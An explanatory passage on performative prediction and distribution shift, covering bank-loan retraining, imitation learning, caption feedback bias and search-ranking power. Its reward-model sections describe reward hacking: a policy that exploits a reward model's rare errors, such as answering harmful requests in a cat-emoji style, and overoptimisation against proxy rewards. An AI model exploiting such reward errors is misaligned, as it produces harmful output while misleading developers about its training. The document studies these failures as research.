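Before the bank uses any model, 60% of applicants with the warning sign default. The model that fits those data best is θ = 0.1, with a test risk of 0.24. Once the bank deploys it, the default rate in this group rises to 62.5% and the risk falls to 0.235. Retraining then gives the following results:

| Model | θ | Predicted default rate, x = +1 | Actual rate after deployment | Performative risk |
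|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.100 | 60.0% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| Retrained once | 0.125 | 62.5% | 63.1% | 0.2328 |
| Retrained twice | 0.131 | 63.1% | 63.3% | 0.2324 |
| Stable model | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| Optimal model | 0.200 | 70.0% | 65.0% | 0.2300 |

Retraining approaches the stable model, whose predictions match what happens. The optimal model has a lower risk, even though it predicts that 70% of these applicants will default and only 65% do. As in the earlier version of the example, overstating the default rate lowers the risk because it pushes the actual rate further from 50%.

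If predictions are self-negating, the test is too optimistic instead. Suppose the bank advises risky applicants, so that ε = −0.25. The first model still has a test risk of 0.24, but its deployed risk is 0.245. Retraining now overshoots, moving the model from 0.1 to 0.075 and then to 0.081, before it settles at 0.08. The optimal model, at 0.067, understates the danger because a stronger warning would push outcomes back towards 50%.

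### Why retraining can settle

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues has three conditions:

- The loss is γ-strongly convex in the parameters. It curves upwards like a bowl, and its slope increases by at least γ for every unit of distance travelled across the bowl.
- The loss is β-smooth. Its slope with respect to the parameters changes by at most β for every unit that the data or the parameters move.
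- The distribution map is ε-sensitive, with ε below γ/β.

Repeated risk minimisation then converges to a unique stable model θ_S from any starting point. After k rounds,

‖θ_k − θ_S‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^k · ‖θ_0 − θ_S‖.

The proof compares two deployed models, θ and φ, whose data differ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖ in Wasserstein distance. Let G(φ) be the best fit to the data from φ, so the risk on those data has zero slope at G(φ). Switching to the data from θ changes the slope at G(φ) by at most βε‖θ − φ‖, because the loss is β-smooth. The loss is also γ-strongly convex, so a point with a small slope is close to the minimum. The new best fit, G(θ), is therefore at most βε‖θ − φ‖/γ from G(φ). This means that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ.

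If that factor is below 1, the map is a contraction, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem, applying it repeatedly leads to the only point that it leaves unchanged. In the bank example, γ and β are both 2, so the factor is 0.25. The distance to the stable model shrinks by three quarters each round, from 0.0333 to 0.0083 to 0.0021.

With a factor of 0.25, four rounds are enough to reduce the distance a hundredfold, but the same reduction can take 44 rounds with a factor of 0.9, or nearly four years of monthly retraining.

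### Why it can fail

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three conditions is missing. Their example without strong convexity uses the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and an outcome y = εθ. Unless y is zero, this loss is a sloping line in θ, so its lowest point is at one end of the range. If y is even slightly positive, the best fit is θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the next best fit is θ = 1, and retraining alternates between the two extremes forever. This happens however small ε is, even though θ = 0 is stable.

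Smoothness prevents a similar jump. Without it, a tiny change in the data could abruptly change the slope of the loss and move the best fit a long way.

In the bank example, retraining can fail to settle on a stable model if the data react too strongly to the predictions. Let ε = −1, so that warnings are very effective. The first model predicts a 60% default rate, so the bank warns borrowers and the rate falls to 50%. The bank retrains, predicts 50% and stops warning anyone, and the rate returns to 60%. A model predicting 55% would be stable, but retraining never reaches it.

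In some cases, no stable model exists. Perdomo and colleagues consider a single prediction θ between 0 and 1, where the outcome is 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Every prediction differs from the outcome it produces, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1. The optimal prediction is 1/2, which still has a squared loss of 0.25.

A developer could avoid this problem by deploying a random mixture of models. If half the deployments predict slightly more than 1/2 and half slightly less, the outcomes average 1/2, so both predictions fit the combined data well. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes an earlier result that many ordinary algorithms for continual learning converge to this randomised stability. The result requires many deployments, and their number grows as a power of the precision the developer wants.

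### How much does the theorem cover?

In Perdomo and colleagues' loan simulation, retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and diverged when they reacted too strongly. The researchers added a penalty for large parameters to make the loss strongly convex, which gave γ ≈ 0.054. Since β was at least 2, the theorem guarantees convergence only for ε below about 0.027.

That limit seems cautious for this problem. Repeated gradient descent, which takes one small step towards the best fit in each round, converged for small ε even though every value tested was too high for the corresponding theorem to apply. The condition ε < γ/β is tight only in the sense that, for any value at or above the limit, there is some problem on which retraining fails.

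The theorem is more restrictive about models because it requires the loss to be convex in the model's parameters, which is not usually true of large neural networks. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that measuring sensitivity by differences in predictions relaxes this requirement but needs stronger assumptions about how people react.

Developers also have only finite samples. In the original analysis, the number of cases needed to get within δ of the stable model grows roughly as 1/(εδ)^m, where m is the number of values recorded per case. The loan data have ten features and one outcome, so halving δ could require about 2,000 times as many cases. Researchers later found a much better rate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a proof that a learner can converge by updating on one new case at a time, provided its updates shrink at the right speed.

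The learner then has to decide whether to deploy the model after every update or collect more cases from the current distribution first. Waiting reduces the number of deployments but uses more data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that frequent deployment works best when the model's influence is weak, and that waiting converges faster when that influence is strong.

### A stable model can be the worst one

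Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes as the data change. Choosing a stable model over an optimal one therefore adds little risk when the model has little influence on its data. However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this bound can be too loose to be useful, and that retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk.

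A numerical version of their example has one parameter θ between −1 and 1. The model influences a quantity z, which equals 0.75θ after deployment. The loss is θ²/2 − θz, so the best fit to any observed z is θ = z. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. The performative risk is θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ², and retraining from θ = 1 gives:

| Round | θ | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.250 |
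| 1 | 0.75 | −0.141 |
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.079 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 |

Each round of retraining finds the best fit to the current data but makes the deployed result worse. The bound guarantees only that the optimal model is within 1.5 of the stable one. This adds no information, because every available model is already within 1 of the stable one.

The negative risks are unimportant, since we could add a constant to the loss. If we instead add z²/2, the loss becomes (θ − z)²/2, half the ordinary squared error. The developer treats z as fixed when she fits the model, so retraining still produces exactly the same sequence of models. But θ = 0 now has a performative risk of 0, the lowest possible. This stable model was the worst under the original loss and is the best under the new one, because the added term changes how the loss depends on the z that the model induces.

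In general, Miller and colleagues find that this can happen when ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, a range in which retraining is certain to converge. When ε is below γ/(2β) and the distribution map meets an additional condition, the performative risk is itself convex. It then has no separate valleys, so a developer can look for the optimum by making small changes to the model and observing how each version scores in deployment.

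### What the data at a stable model cannot show

Suppose the bank with ε = 0.25 has reached its stable model and considers switching to the optimal one. On its current data, the stable model has a risk of 0.2322 and the optimal model has a risk of 0.2367, so the bank would reject the switch. But if it deployed the optimal model, the default rates would change and that model's risk would fall to 0.2300.

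More data from the stable model would not help, for the same reason as in the three towns with identical logs. A second bank, whose predictions have no influence, could have exactly the same data. Switching would raise that bank's risk to 0.2367.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data that a stable model produces do not refute the belief that it is the best model. A developer can test for stability by retraining the model and seeing whether it improves, but there is no equally simple test for optimality.

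If the bank keeps only its latest data, it loses relevant information from its older records. The default rate was 60% before it used a model and 62.5% under the first one, which suggests that predictions affect defaults. If the bank knew that the relationship was linear and that nothing else had changed, it could calculate the optimal model from those two rates.

### Why the optimal model steers

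Among 1,000 applicants with the warning sign, 600 would default if the bank treated everyone alike, about 633 under the stable model, and 650 under the optimal model. Compared with the stable model, the optimal model causes about 17 more defaults in this group and 17 fewer among 1,000 applicants without the sign. It reduces the bank's squared loss by 0.0022.

Minimising performative risk rewards this kind of steering because the loss measures only how well predictions match outcomes, not how much defaults harm the applicants.

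Repeated risk minimisation treats the current data as fixed in every round, so it doesn't search for such opportunities and stops at θ = 0.133. But if the bank tried slightly different models and kept those with the lowest live loss, θ would gradually move from 0.133 to 0.2. This selection would act like the outer loop in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

A model is therefore "optimal" only with respect to the chosen loss. An applicant could reasonably prefer the stable model, which at least predicts default rates correctly, although its predictions also raise defaults among people with the warning sign.

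### When a pilot misleads

So far we have assumed that everyone reacts to a model in the same way. In practice, developers often try a model on a small sample of people before releasing it to everyone, and the two groups may react differently. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what developers can learn from such a sample when the sample, the wider population or both respond to predictions.

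They find that in the worst case, people in the sample behave as the model predicts and the rest of the population does the opposite. They give the example of a navigation company that tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. If the test drivers behave as predicted and the other drivers do the opposite, retraining on data from the test drivers takes the model further from what the company needs.

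The bank example shows how this can happen. Let the pilot branch have ε = 0.25, while customers elsewhere have ε = −0.25.

| Model | Risk at the pilot branch | Risk elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| First model, θ = 0.1 | 0.2350 | 0.2450 |
| Pilot's stable model, θ = 0.133 | 0.2322 | 0.2500 |
| Pilot's optimal model, θ = 0.2 | 0.2300 | 0.2700 |

At the pilot branch, each model in the table does better than the one above it, but at the other branches each does worse. At those other branches, the pilot's stable model does no better than a model that predicts 50% for everyone, and the pilot's optimal model does worse.

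Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on the difference. One of their bounds concerns a model that developers retrain on a sample that reacts to predictions and then apply to the original population. Two of the bound's three parts depend on the size of the sample and the flexibility of the models, and shrink as the sample grows. The third depends on m/n, the share of people in the sample whose data change in response to predictions. If that share stays at 3%, this part does not vanish, even with millions of people. It also increases with the number of retraining rounds, and can grow exponentially if people and models both react strongly.

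The first model, fitted before anyone reacts, therefore has the tightest guarantee. Rodemann and colleagues recommend using it for the wider population and using the later rounds to estimate how many people will react. This is sensible advice for someone who does not know how the population will respond, because the guarantee covers the worst case. But the theory does not estimate how often the worst case occurs. If the population responds as the pilot did, retraining is better, as the first column of the table shows.

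### German job seekers

Many public employment services predict who is likely to stay unemployed for a long time and offer these people scarce places in training programmes. If the training works, people the model classed as high-risk find jobs, which changes the data.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their bounds with records from the German Federal Employment Agency. They took 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012 and fitted a logistic regression to estimate each person's probability of remaining unemployed. Within 14 days, at least one feature had changed in the records of 1,816 people, about 3% of the total. Under their bound, with 95% confidence, a model retrained on the changed data has an error on the original population that exceeds its training error by at most about 0.3 nats, the unit of the logistic loss.

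This guarantee is loose, since a model that gives everyone a 50% chance has a loss of only 0.69 nats. About 0.29 of the 0.3 comes from the 3% of people whose records changed, and only 0.01 from the limited size of the sample, so collecting more records would hardly improve the guarantee.

A second exercise simulated a training programme for another 41,585 job seekers. Training went to the people with the highest predicted risk, and the share who received it varied from 1% to 50%. The simulation assumed that training always worked, so every participant who would have stayed unemployed found a job. The bound on the difference between the model's error in the sample and its error in the whole population rose as more people received training.

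Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. An agency that helps more people has less reliable evidence about how its model will perform on others. The exercise supports this only indirectly, because it shows that an upper limit rises but does not measure actual errors. Rodemann and colleagues call the study a "mere illustration", since a real application would need records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable. The first exercise also cannot show which of the 1,816 changes were responses to a prediction and which would have happened anyway.

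The agency would presumably accept some loss of certainty to get more people into work. The trade-off matters more if the agency later treats the same data as a clean test of the model.

### When feedback amplifies bias

Models also shape their future training data by producing some of it. For example, photo captions written by a model may end up on the web, where developers collect them to train the next model.

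Suppose a developer has 1,000 human-written captions for photographs of cooks, and 60% of the captions call the cook "she". When a photograph gives no clue to the cook's gender, a model that always writes "she" is right 60% of the time. A model that chooses at random, writing "she" in 60% of cases and "he" in 40%, is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so it gets a lower test score.

Suppose the developer adds 1,000 of the model's captions to the training data in every round and retrains. With the first model, the share of "she" in the data rises from 60% to 80% after one round, 87% after two and 96% after nine. With the second model, it stays at about 60%, apart from random variation.

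Taori and Hashimoto (2023) studied a simple model of such feedback and, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, identified consistent calibration as a sufficient condition for stability. Calibration here roughly means that a model's outputs have the same mix of labels as its training data, as with the second caption model. It keeps an existing bias from growing but doesn't remove it. If the original captions misrepresented how many cooks are women, later models would repeat the error.

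Small failures of calibration can accumulate. If each model uses "she" 2 percentage points more often than its training data does, and each new model trains only on the previous model's output, the share of "she" rises from 60% to 80% in ten rounds. If people write half of every new training set and 60% of their captions still use "she", the share levels off at 62% in the training data and 64% in the model's output.

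Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a related result by Bertrand and colleagues (2023), who proved that retraining a generative model on its own output converges if generated data make up a small enough part of the training set. Developers who collect data from the web can control that proportion only if they can tell which data came from models.

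## How can a small test error lead to a large failure?

In the bank example, induced shift built up over several rounds of retraining. A policy can also cause a shift within a single run, because each action affects the situation it acts in next. Suppose a developer records a skilled driver and trains a policy to steer the same way. The recordings nearly always show the car in the middle of its lane. If the policy lets the car drift towards the edge of the road, it receives views that are rare in its training and test data, so it may steer badly and the car may drift further.

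Something similar can happen when a policy maximises a reward function that another model learned from examples. The learned reward may be accurate on almost all of the test data, but training pushes the policy towards the exceptions where the reward is too high.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the developer records the situations the expert meets (states) and the actions the expert takes, then trains a model to predict the action from the state.

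Consider a task with T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. On the expert's states, the policy chooses a different action from the expert with an average probability of ε. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the policy's mistakes can compound, and gave a bound that grows with the square of T:

expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε.

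The bound follows from looking at the first mistake. Until then, the policy has copied every action, so it is in a state the expert would have reached, and the test error applies. The chance of at least one mistake in T steps is at most Tε. After a mistake, the policy may reach states that the test did not cover. In the worst case, it then has the maximum loss of 1 at every remaining step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying the chance of a mistake by this total gives T²ε.

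With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the policy makes a mistake in at most 10% of runs, and each of those runs has a cost of at most 100, so the expected cost is at most 10. If every mistake had a cost of 1 and no later consequences, the expected cost would be 0.1. For a task twice as long, the bound would rise to 40, while the expected cost without later consequences would rise to 0.2.

A policy reaches the full expected cost of 10 if it makes all its mistakes at the first step. It errs there 10% of the time and copies the expert perfectly in every later state on the expert's path, so its average error is 0.001. If the chance of a mistake is instead 0.001 at every step and the policy never recovers, the expected cost is about 4.9.

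*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a similar case in sequence prediction, where a model predicts each output from the previous one. During training the model always receives the correct previous output, but in use it receives its own. By the paper's formula, an error rate of 0.1% in training can lead to about 4.7 mistakes per 100 outputs. Here the accuracy term is small, and almost all of the deployed error comes from the shift term.

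### Collecting data where the policy goes

A developer can reduce this problem by asking the expert about the states that the policy actually reaches. Ross and colleagues call their method DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works as follows:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
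4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and return to step 2.

After several rounds, the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

DAgger resembles the retraining in the bank example, except that the developer keeps the old data instead of training only on the latest. The shift is also simpler, because the policy changes which states occur but not the expert's answer for a given state. This makes it an induced covariate shift without concept shift.

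Ross and colleagues prove a better bound for a policy whose error is ε on the states it visits itself. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. The policy's expected cost is then at most uTε higher than the expert's.

We can see why by starting with a run in which the expert takes every action, then giving the policy the first step, the first two, and so on until it takes all T. Each change gives the policy one more step, which it takes from a state it reached itself. The policy disagrees with the expert on these steps with average probability ε, and each disagreement adds at most u to the expected loss, so the T changes together add at most uTε. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 3, this is 0.3.

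The value of u depends on how easily the expert can recover. A driver can usually steer back from the edge of a lane within a few steps. But if one wrong turn sends the car off a cliff, u may be close to T, and the bound is no better than before.

DAgger's guarantee requires roughly uT rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Its bound adds a constant and replaces ε with the error of the best available policy on all the states collected. If no available policy can handle both the middle of the road and its edges, more rounds won't help.

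Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A simple linear controller trained with behaviour cloning kept falling off, and more laps from the human expert did not help because most of them were very similar. The controller trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert's examples never included getting away from one. DAgger collected examples of this situation, and its best version travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, out of about 4,250.

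The gain was smaller when Ross and colleagues used DAgger to recognise handwritten words one letter at a time, with accuracy rising from 83.6% to 85.5%. The policy's earlier predictions affected only a small part of each input, the identity of the previous letter, and did not change the image of the current letter.

### When longer tasks are no harder

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the T²ε bound can be too pessimistic about behaviour cloning on long tasks when training uses the logarithmic loss, a common choice. This loss penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. Developers use the same loss to train language models to predict text.

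Suppose the developer has n complete demonstrations by an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, and the expert's policy is one of N candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R · ln(2N/δ) / n,

where R is the largest total reward available in one run. The number of steps does not appear. With 10,000 demonstrations, a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 1.4% of R. If the task has a single reward of 1 for success, this is 0.014, whether it takes 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R = T and the shortfall can still grow in proportion to T, but not to T².

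The older argument bounds the chance of any mistake by adding up the error rates for all T steps. Foster and colleagues instead treat each demonstration as a single example and bound the chance that the policy departs from it anywhere. Ross and Bagnell's bound is still correct when ε is all we know about the policy.

The new result requires the policy to use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, because learning a separate policy for each step brings back a factor of T. If the expert acts partly at random and every step counts, the developer may need a number of demonstrations that grows with T².

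Without further assumptions about the candidates, interactive methods such as DAgger cannot improve on the linear growth. They can still help when each step has its own policy. Foster and colleagues also warn that their result may not account for models that cannot represent the expert exactly. The linear controller in *Super Tux Kart* probably couldn't reproduce a human's steering exactly, which may be one reason extra laps did not help.

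Foster and colleagues also trained policies for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game while varying the length of the task. Once they adjusted for the total reward available, longer tasks were no harder to imitate.

### Small errors in continuous actions

A policy that chooses between "left" and "right" can match the expert exactly, but one that chooses a steering angle will almost always be slightly off. Under the 0-1 loss, its error could be 100% even if every angle is within a hundredth of a degree of the expert's. The earlier bounds are then useless, so developers have to measure how far the policy's actions are from the expert's.

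Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that small errors in imitating an expert can compound exponentially. They construct problems in which the error in use over T steps is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the error achievable on the expert's data, until it reaches a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

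The result is surprising because the constructed systems are stable. Any disturbance quickly dies out, whether the controller does nothing or the expert is in control. Imitating the expert is still difficult because the policy does not know exactly how the system responds to its actions.

Suppose a developer has one of two machines, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy keeps its own machine stable but would make the other unstable, and the demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell which machine the developer has. Doing nothing would be safe on both machines, but it would not imitate either expert. Any smooth policy that imitates the expert well will make at least one of the machines unstable.

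The proof covers policies that vary smoothly with the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. Other kinds of policy can avoid the problem. In a simulation of one of the constructed systems, ordinary behaviour cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing random noise, did better, and improved further when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. Behaviour cloning can also work well if the demonstrations are varied enough. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system itself may be unstable, the error of any method that uses only demonstrations grows exponentially in the worst case.

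The walking robot that Foster and colleagues used also has continuous actions, yet its errors did not grow with the length of the task. Exponential growth is therefore a risk in some continuous problems, and a good score on the expert's data does not rule it out.

### Summaries of summaries

A language model's inputs can also become unlike its training data when it works on its own earlier output. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book.

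Wu and colleagues produced training examples for the upper levels by using an existing model to write the lower-level summaries. The newly trained model wrote different summaries, so the inputs to its upper levels no longer came from the training distribution. They called this auto-induced distributional shift, citing Krueger and colleagues, and thought it was worse later in the book and especially at higher levels.

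They therefore trained the model on passages from the start of a book until its summaries looked reasonable, and only then added the next level. They did not measure the shift systematically, but they found that more training on passages generally led to better-rated summaries one level up, presumably because the inputs to that level had improved. The shift evidently did not stop the method from working, since a model trained only on the first part of the process could already summarise complete books.

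### Accurate rewards and bad policies

A policy trained by imitation reaches unfamiliar states by accident, whereas one trained to maximise a learned reward may reach them because the learned reward there is too high.

Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal even though its reward function was correct. In RLHF, however, the reward function is itself a learned model, and it can be wrong even if the people who compare the answers never make a mistake.

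In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call the result an error-regret mismatch. The reward model has a low error on its data distribution, but a policy that maximises the learned reward has high regret. Regret is how far a policy's true return (its total reward, with later rewards discounted) falls short of the best available. Fluri and colleagues scale it so that the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1.

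A data distribution is called safe if it rules out such a mismatch. For an allowed error ε and an allowed regret L, this means that every policy that is optimal for a reward model with average error at most ε on that distribution has regret below L. Otherwise the distribution is unsafe. The average error is the average difference between the learned and true rewards, as a fraction of the range of true rewards.

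The paper proves that any data distribution that covers every combination of state and action is safe if ε is small enough. As the average error approaches zero, the learned reward must approach the true reward everywhere, so eventually the same policies are good under both.

How small does ε have to be? Lukas Fluri gives the bound in an online summary of the paper. In simplified form, it guarantees safety if

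ε < c · (probability of the least-covered state-action pair) · L / √2,

where c depends on the task and is at most 1. If the least-covered pair makes up one in a million of the data and the allowed regret is 0.1, the permitted error is at most about 7 in 100 million.

The least-covered pair matters because a large error there barely affects the average. If the average error is 0.1% of the range of true rewards, the error on a pair that makes up a millionth of the data could be 1,000 times that range. Fluri and colleagues show that the bound is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof could not relax it much.

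A developer also could not easily check that a reward model meets this requirement. Even if the model made no errors in testing, she would need about 42 million independent cases to conclude with 95% confidence that its average error is below 7 in 100 million. For a chatbot, one in a million is also far too high a probability for the least-covered answer. If we count only 20-word answers with 10,000 possible words in each position, there are 10⁸⁰ of them, so the least-covered answer has a probability of at most 10⁻⁸⁰.

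### A rare style of answer

In practice, developers can reduce error only to some fixed level ε. Fluri and colleagues show that a data distribution is then unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and the state-action pairs it visits make up less than a fraction ε of the data.

The proof constructs a reward model that matches the true reward everywhere except on what the bad policy does, where it gives a very high reward. Its average error is small because the data contain so few of these cases, but the bad policy is optimal under this reward model.

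Fluri's example is a chatbot that should refuse requests such as how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as in another language or with a cat emoji in place of every space. Suppose that a refusal has a true reward of 1 and a harmful answer 0, and that harmful answers in the cat-emoji style make up 0.05% of both the training data and a held-out test set. A reward model could give those answers 1.01 and score everything else exactly right. Its average error would be about 0.05% on both sets. But a policy that maximised this reward would answer every harmful request in cat-emoji style, even though such answers were only 0.05% of the test data.

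The developer could add more examples of this style, but there may be too many styles to cover them all. Suppose the allowed error is 0.1% and there are 2,000 styles of harmful answer, each with its own bad policy. The styles' shares of the data add up to at most 100%, so whatever mix the developer chooses, at least one style makes up no more than 0.05% of the data, which is below the allowed error. In general, if there are at least 1/ε bad policies with no states and actions in common, every data distribution is unsafe. More data can help only if it lowers the reward model's error.

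### What a penalty for moving away can do

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this distance by how much the probabilities of the answers have changed. The penalty is a form of regularisation, which discourages extreme solutions.

Fluri and colleagues also find that, with regularisation, the trained policy will have lower regret than the starting model if the data cover everything, the reward model's error is small enough and the penalty leaves room for improvement. But the required error may again be unrealistically small. For a fixed error, they prove that data sampled from the starting model are unsafe if every prompt has a bad answer to which that model gives a low enough probability. They expect this to be common, since language models give most of their probability to a tiny fraction of all possible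 answers.

The penalty may fail because it grows only with the logarithm of an answer's rarity. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer with probability one in a billion. A policy that always gives that answer has a KL divergence of ln(10⁹) ≈ 20.7 from the starting model. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the penalty is 2.07 units of reward. If the reward model mistakenly gives the harmful answer a reward of 4 when a refusal gets 1, switching to the harmful answer raises the reward by 3 units, which is more than the penalty. The mistake adds only 4 in a billion to the average error on answers sampled from the starting model.

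### How likely is the worst case?

These results concern the worst case. One bad reward model is enough for a data distribution to count as unsafe, even if no real training procedure would produce that model. Fluri says that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory predicts, and that nobody has determined to what extent such failures explain errors in real systems. He calls the results weak evidence that current alignment techniques are not mature enough for high-stakes use.

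Experiments show that reward models can fail on new behaviour. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues used reward models trained alongside one agent to train new agents from scratch. Some of the reward models failed when reused, although how badly seemed to depend on the design of the reward model and the data. A new agent may try things that the original agent had stopped doing by the end of its training.

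For language models, the best-known experiments are by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on pairs of answers that the gold model had labelled. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and measured the gold reward, which generally rose at first and later fell. This fall is called overoptimisation.

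One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward closely followed

gold reward = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward is highest at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from 22,000 would be no better than choosing from six.

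Simple random error would not produce this fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer whose proxy reward is 2 points above average would then have an expected gold reward 1 point above average. The proxy exaggerates the improvement, but a higher proxy reward still means a higher expected gold reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have some other distribution or that something besides noise must be involved. One possibility is that the proxy makes larger errors on unusual answers, as in Fluri's example.

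Larger proxies and more training data generally gave better results. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence, so it worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding about the penalty may depend on their training settings.

Methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, do not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that a formula Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

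Developers therefore need to know how far they can optimise with the data they have. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model in which the true rewards of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M different answers and, because the rewards are independent, provides no information about any others. Even a perfect learner can do no better than pick the best of those 2M answers, whose reward is on average at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the mean. This limit is 3.9 standard deviations for a thousand comparisons and 5.4 for a million, so a thousand times more data raises it by less than 40%.

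The KL divergence K also limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations. Together, the two limits suggest that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln M and K. A developer should therefore let K grow in line with ln M, since a smaller K wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested this rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. This suggests that overoptimisation is often regular enough to predict, which we would not expect from the worst-case theory alone.

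The simple model used by Aouad and colleagues does not settle how safe optimisation is in general. They describe a closely related model by Marklund and colleagues (2026), in which an agent that optimises over a large set of outcomes performs catastrophically with high probability. The experiments measured average reward according to another model, called the gold model, so they could miss failures that are rare or that the gold model does not detect. For example, if a chatbot gave a cat-emoji answer to one prompt in 10,000, its average reward would hardly change.

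## What has been observed in recommender systems and chatbots?

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold model's standards stayed the same whatever the language model wrote. But a feed may alter real users' opinions, or a chatbot may persuade them, and either system might score better as a result.

Reports of such effects often fail to separate three claims that need different evidence. The first, influence, is that the system changed people, which researchers can test with a randomised experiment such as an A/B test. The second, benefit, is that the change in people raised the system's score. This corresponds to the shift term, so testing it requires comparing the same system's scores on people who have changed and people who have not. A feed that switches to angrier posts might get more clicks because people click on angry posts, even if nobody's opinions change. The third, selection,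 is that training favoured the behaviour because of this benefit. Researchers can test this by varying the training, as Krueger and colleagues did when they ran their simulated news site with and without an outer loop.

### How much does position decide a click?

A search engine puts the page it expects a user to want at the top, and the top position itself attracts clicks. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this effect in *An engine not a camera*. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before the page became visible. This took about 40 milliseconds, too little for users to notice. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers used the extension during their everyday searches. After cleaning, the data contained 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

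On unaltered Google pages, 43% of clicks went to the first ordinary result. When the extension swapped that result with the second, its share fell to 24%. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points, more than half of its clicks. Shopping boxes and adverts also drew clicks away. On pages where Google would normally show a shopping box, adverts, boxes and a drop of one place together reduced clicks on the first result by 66%. These pages made up only 3.2% of the recorded events, so the 66% figure is less certain.

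The experiment is relevant to the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring Google's own price-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down the results, often by several places, and shown its own in prominent boxes. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use the result to put a lower limit on Google's performative power, P. For each search, let z be 1 if the user clicks the result that Google ranked first, and 0 otherwise. Then

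P = the largest value, over the available arrangements a, of the average of |z under a − z under the current arrangement|.

Nobody can observe the same search under two arrangements. But the average size of the individual changes is at least as large as the change in the average, because gains and losses can cancel out in the average. The click rates therefore give P ≥ 0.27. The true value could be higher, since the extension used only a few mild rearrangements.

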